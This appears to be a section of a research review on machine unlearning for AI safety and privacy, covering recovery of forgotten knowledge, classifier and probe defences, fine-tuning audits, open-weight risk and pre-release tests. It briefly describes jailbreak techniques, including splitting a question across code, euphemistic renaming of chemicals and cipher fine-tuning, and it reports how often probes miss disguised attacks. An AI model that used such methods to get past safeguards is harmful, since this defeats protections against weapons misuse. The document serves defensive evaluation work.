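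Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that unlearning can't be a complete answer to dangerous capabilities, however good the methods become. Their reason is that a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, whereas a fact can be fairly localised. A model that has forgotten how to exploit a particular security flaw might work it out again from ordinary programming concepts. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove those concepts too. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about chemistry, where a school curriculum is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

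Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model with no detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might not recognise and avoid them when it writes code. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on who is asking. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks only about one harmless-looking reaction they don't understand. No forget set could include every question of this kind.

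Both papers argue from examples, and neither tests how often a model rebuilds what it has lost. Making a weapon also takes much more than a formula. But the argument, like the similar one about filtering, gets stronger as models get better at reasoning.

Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about privacy, which they call the most viable use of unlearning because the target is specific, identifiable data. Such data is a more specific target than a capability, but that doesn't make it easy to unlearn. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the dates they had made a model unlearn, and a date is about as specific as a target can be. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and Barez and colleagues point out that each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged, so the losses add up.

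### The case for imperfect unlearning

Defenders of unlearning can accept most of this and still want to use it. Even if a skilled attacker can undo it, unlearning still stops most other people, because few chatbot users will fine-tune a model to get a stranger's address, and they can't do so when a company runs the model itself. If unlearning makes accidental disclosure less common, it prevents real harm even though the address is still in the weights. Bogen and colleagues criticize unlearning but also expect it to have some limited benefits.

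Experiments support using unlearning as one safeguard among several. Circuit breaking, a close relative of RMU, withstands retraining much less well than filtering the training data does. But O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did better than filtering when the attacker could only add 16 worked examples to the prompt. It also makes up for filtering's weakness against hazardous text in the prompt, though only until someone fine-tunes the model.

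The strength of this reply depends on what people do because of the unlearning. If a company applies unlearning to a private model and changes nothing else, the worst likely result is some damage to the model's other abilities. If the company takes a low test score as proof of removal, it may publish the weights, drop a filter or tell a regulator that the data is gone. Publishing the weights gives the model to people who can reverse the unlearning, and the company can't recall the copies they download.

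## Choosing tests and safeguards for each kind of release

How thoroughly a model has to forget depends mainly on what other people can do to it. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can only send prompts to a hosted model from attackers who download the weights and retrain them. A fine-tuning service falls between the two, because its customers change the weights without seeing them.

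| Release | What outsiders can do | Failure that matters most | Claim a developer could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, prompts only | Ask anything, as often as they like | Narrow forgetting | Users who make a stated effort rarely get the information |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also train a private copy on their own data | Narrow forgetting, and reversal by small training jobs | The same, after the company has retested each customised copy |
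| Open weights | Retrain, compress, merge or take apart the model | Both, at any budget an attacker can afford | Recovery costs at least a stated amount, or the recovered model adds little to what is already available |

### Hosted models that users can only prompt

If users can only send prompts, reversible forgetting matters mainly if the weights leak or the company itself changes the model.

The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) recommends that developers who rely on prompts and filters state whether they are claiming suppression, access control or removal, and that they support any claim of removal with evidence from recovery tests.

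Every prompt and answer passes through the company's servers, so the company can add defences after release. The main ones are classifiers, models that judge whether a prompt or answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers. An earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers found ways around both checks. Some scattered a question across a long piece of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless on its own.

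The newer system reads each answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. To save computing power, a linear probe on the model's own activations screens all traffic first. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the two:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

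| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer checked separately | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems by security, so the evidence for the drop in cost is stronger. In about 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme found such attacks on the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that disguised both prompt and answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult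 science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe which averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that scores a prompt by its most suspicious stretch of ten tokens missed only 3%, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to classify the same attacks, missed 14% of the multi-turn ones and 21% of the disguised ones. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts for which the probe's score was inconclusive gave a lower overall error than using either alone,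 although the margins of error were wide.

These systems screen for content about weapons and hacking, so the results don't show how well a similar filter would stop a model from revealing someone's diagnosis. A sentence that reveals a diagnosis can look like any other sentence about a person.

### Hosted models that customers can fine-tune

A customer who fine-tunes a model can reverse its unlearning without meaning to. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced K-FADE, one of the methods that Shone and Dunlap later found to hide answers behind a trigger. K-FADE takes a few steps of gradient ascent and adjusts each to change the model's outputs on the retain set as little as possible. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did. Fine-tuning on harmless biology papers for 200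 steps then restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. With RMU and another earlier method, 200 steps on Wikipedia text were enough to do this, but the same training restored less of the accuracy lost to K-FADE.

Because the provider still holds the weights, it can repair the customer's copy. It stores the change that unlearning made to the base model and adds it again after the customer's training:

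$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{customer}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Reapplying the stored change takes very little compute, and it lowered accuracy again even when the fine-tuning data came from the forget set. K-FADE's stored change worked better for this than the other methods' stored changes. However, McKinney and colleagues tried only three sets of training data, none designed to survive the repair, and a customer who expected the repair might be able to design a set that does.

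Providers can also screen fine-tuning jobs before the new model goes into service. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent that can read the training data and question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. They tested the agent on five harmless jobs and eight attacks whose training data got past ordinary content moderation. One attack taught a model to converse in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the training examples and used it to ask both versions of the model how to make a bomb, which the fine-tuned version answered while the original gave a confused reply.

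At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks, compared with 23.1% when it could only read the training data. Each set-up had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so the 1% is a single false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm reduced the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. An agent with fewer tools still detected 45.3% at that stricter level, so the best set-up depends on how many false alarms a provider can accept.

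These attacks aimed to make models misbehave, not to restore unlearned facts. An auditor looking for malicious data has no reason to flag Wikipedia text, so the provider should also rerun its forgetting tests on each customised model. Those tests will need more than a few sample questions. In *CANARY* (2026), a check of models' written answers detected harmful medical advice only once it made up 7.5% of the fine-tuning data. The paper proposes looking for such contamination in the models' activations instead.

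A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. In May 2026, OpenAI notified developers of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to an email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models they have already customised will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

### Open weights

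A developer that has published a model's weights can't screen prompts or repair other people's copies. Users can easily leave out classifiers, and even where classifiers run, they can't stop anyone from retraining the model, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can defeat the newer tamper-resistance methods too.

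Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found that no method they tried could remove a skill or a set of facts while also withstanding attacks on the weights and leaving neighbouring skills intact. They conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They tested harmless substitutes, such as film directors and the programming language Perl, in models of at most 8 billion parameters. The methods might behave differently on weapons knowledge in a much larger model, but a developer would need evidence for that before relying on them.

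Filtering the training data has a better record on language models, though it needs the same tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective in protein models but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

Since a determined attacker can probably recover the missing knowledge or teach it to the model, a developer may do better to show how dangerous the model is after an attack. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available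 from open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This approach doesn't depend on unlearning having worked, which is its main advantage. But if every developer compares its model with the latest open release, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. The comparison also doesn't help with privacy, because a private person's address may not be in any other model.

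A developer that can't defend an open release can withhold the weights and offer *vetted access*, which means checking who users are before letting them use sensitive abilities. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. In May 2026 it extended access for approved developers and US government partners who work on biological defence (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In October it added a plan for eligible academic laboratories, which must apply (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Removable modules such as GRAM's would suit this arrangement.

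Vetting depends on recognising bad applicants and keeping approved accounts secure, and there seems to be no public measurement of how often either fails. It may also be possible to copy closed tools. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection.

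### Whether suppression is enough

The case for suppression is strongest for a hosted model with several other defences. Most of the harm comes from what the model tells people, and outsiders can't reach information that no prompt brings out. An attacker has to get past the unlearning, the probe and the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and classifiers tend to miss different attacks, which is why combining them helped. The company can also watch for new attacks and respond within days. Removal is slow, often damages other abilities and may not work, so a company that insists on it could leave people exposed in the meantime. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accepts suppression as sufficient when the only threat is users extracting copyrighted text through prompts.

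One reason to remove information from a model's weights is that the weights can outlast the safeguards around them. Someone may steal the weights, a later owner may publish them, or the company itself may compress or retrain the model for another product, and any of these can disable several defences at once. Anthropic says its own refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but don't change the knowledge stored in the model. Filters also can't resolve the complaint of a person who never agreed to the use of their data. And if the information is gone, the company doesn't have to anticipate every prompt that might reveal it.

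Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides specify who can change the weights. Suppression with good monitoring is a reasonable choice if only the company can change them and the aim is to prevent disclosure, but not if anyone can. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also calls for true forgetting where attackers may have access to the model, but adds that no current method reliably provides it. For open weights, the realistic choices are therefore to filter the data before training, show that the model is acceptable even when fully attacked, or not publish the weights.

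Even when a model is hosted, people still disagree about how likely its weights are to be stolen, which depends more on the company's security than on unlearning. They also disagree about whether someone is entitled to have their data removed from the weights even if nobody can see it there.

A company can partly meet that second demand by suppressing the information now and leaving it out of the next model it trains. To do this, it needs a list of deletion requests and records of which documents went into training and where they came from. The list should identify the deleted documents without storing their text. If the company also saved copies of the weights during training, it may be able to restart training from a point before the model saw the data, as SISA does.

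### Tests to run before release

Proud and Fram express the standard for open weights as a worst case. Suppose $a$ is an attack within a budget $B$, $f$ is a question format, and $\text{ship}$ converts the weights to the form that users receive. The model passes if

$$\max_{a\in A(B),\;f\in F}\text{Accuracy}_f\big(\text{ship}(a(\theta))\big)\le\tau$$

and if the damage to other abilities stays below a second limit. A developer should choose the limits before seeing any results. The same standard works for a prompt-only model if $A(B)$ contains prompting strategies instead of training runs.

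A full plan has seven parts:

1. Test facts about the target that the original model knew but the unlearning method never trained on.

2. Ask for each fact in several formats and languages, and sample several answers. Proud and Fram trained a model to refuse questions about places, and it refused all 159 test questions. They then listed possible answers and asked about each one, yes or no. When the list included the right answer, the model favoured it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original.

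3. Test neighbouring skills throughout unlearning, not just at the end. When Proud and Fram changed all 36 layers of a model to remove Perl, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. In a later set of five runs, three damaged another programming language, Bash, beyond the limit before they had removed enough Perl.

4. Train linear probes on the unlearned model and, where possible, on a retrained control, and compare their scores.

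5. Retrain the model with rising budgets, on unrelated text, related text and some of the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing others is especially useful when there is no control. Budgets should start very low. In all five runs where Proud and Fram removed Perl cleanly by editing a single layer, eight examples brought back at least half of the lost performance.

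6. Test the exact version that will ship. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and publish 16-bit ones. In one common 16-bit format, a change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size can disappear. In two runs, one for each of two methods, the saved 16-bit models had lost much less of their Perl knowledge than the models in training seemed to have lost, by a factor of 2.3 to 7.2. Rounding can also hide a successful attack. It erased 82% of what the gentlest attack had recovered, but almost nothing when the attacker trained with larger steps.

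7. Repeat the tests after every update, including new safety training and new compression. Unlearning settings also need fresh tuning, since those that work on one model or dataset often fail on another, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup*.

A developer whose users can only prompt the model should put most of its effort into the second and third tests, and use relearning tests to estimate how easily someone who stole the weights could restore the forgotten knowledge. A fine-tuning provider should run relearning tests through its own service, with the service's screening and repairs switched on. An open-weight developer needs to run all seven tests and should let outsiders choose some of the attacks.

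### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer makes a model unlearn a set of facts and tests it with 500 four-choice questions. The developer then gives the unlearned model and a retrained control the same further training, which doesn't contain the answers.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 64% | 30% | 58% |
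| Retrained control | – | 33% | 36% |

Before the further training, the unlearned model looks like a success, because it scores slightly below a model that never saw the facts. Afterwards, it has regained 28 of the 34 points it had lost:

$$\frac{58-30}{64-30}=\frac{28}{34}\approx 82\%$$

This figure shows how much of the unlearning the training reversed, but not why. The control gained three points from the same training, perhaps because it got better at ruling out unlikely answers. The unlearned model scored $58-36=22$ points higher than the control. With 500 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it, and the weights must have kept much of the information.

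The developer could still offer this model to users who can only send prompts, if the model also passes the format tests and the developer adds a classifier. The developer shouldn't offer fine-tuning unless it tests and repairs each customer's copy. The 30% figure isn't enough to justify describing the facts as removed or publishing the weights.

Suppose a later version scores 38% after the same training. That is 2 points above the control, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with 500 questions. The developer can then say that this amount of training recovered no measurable knowledge, and should try a larger amount.
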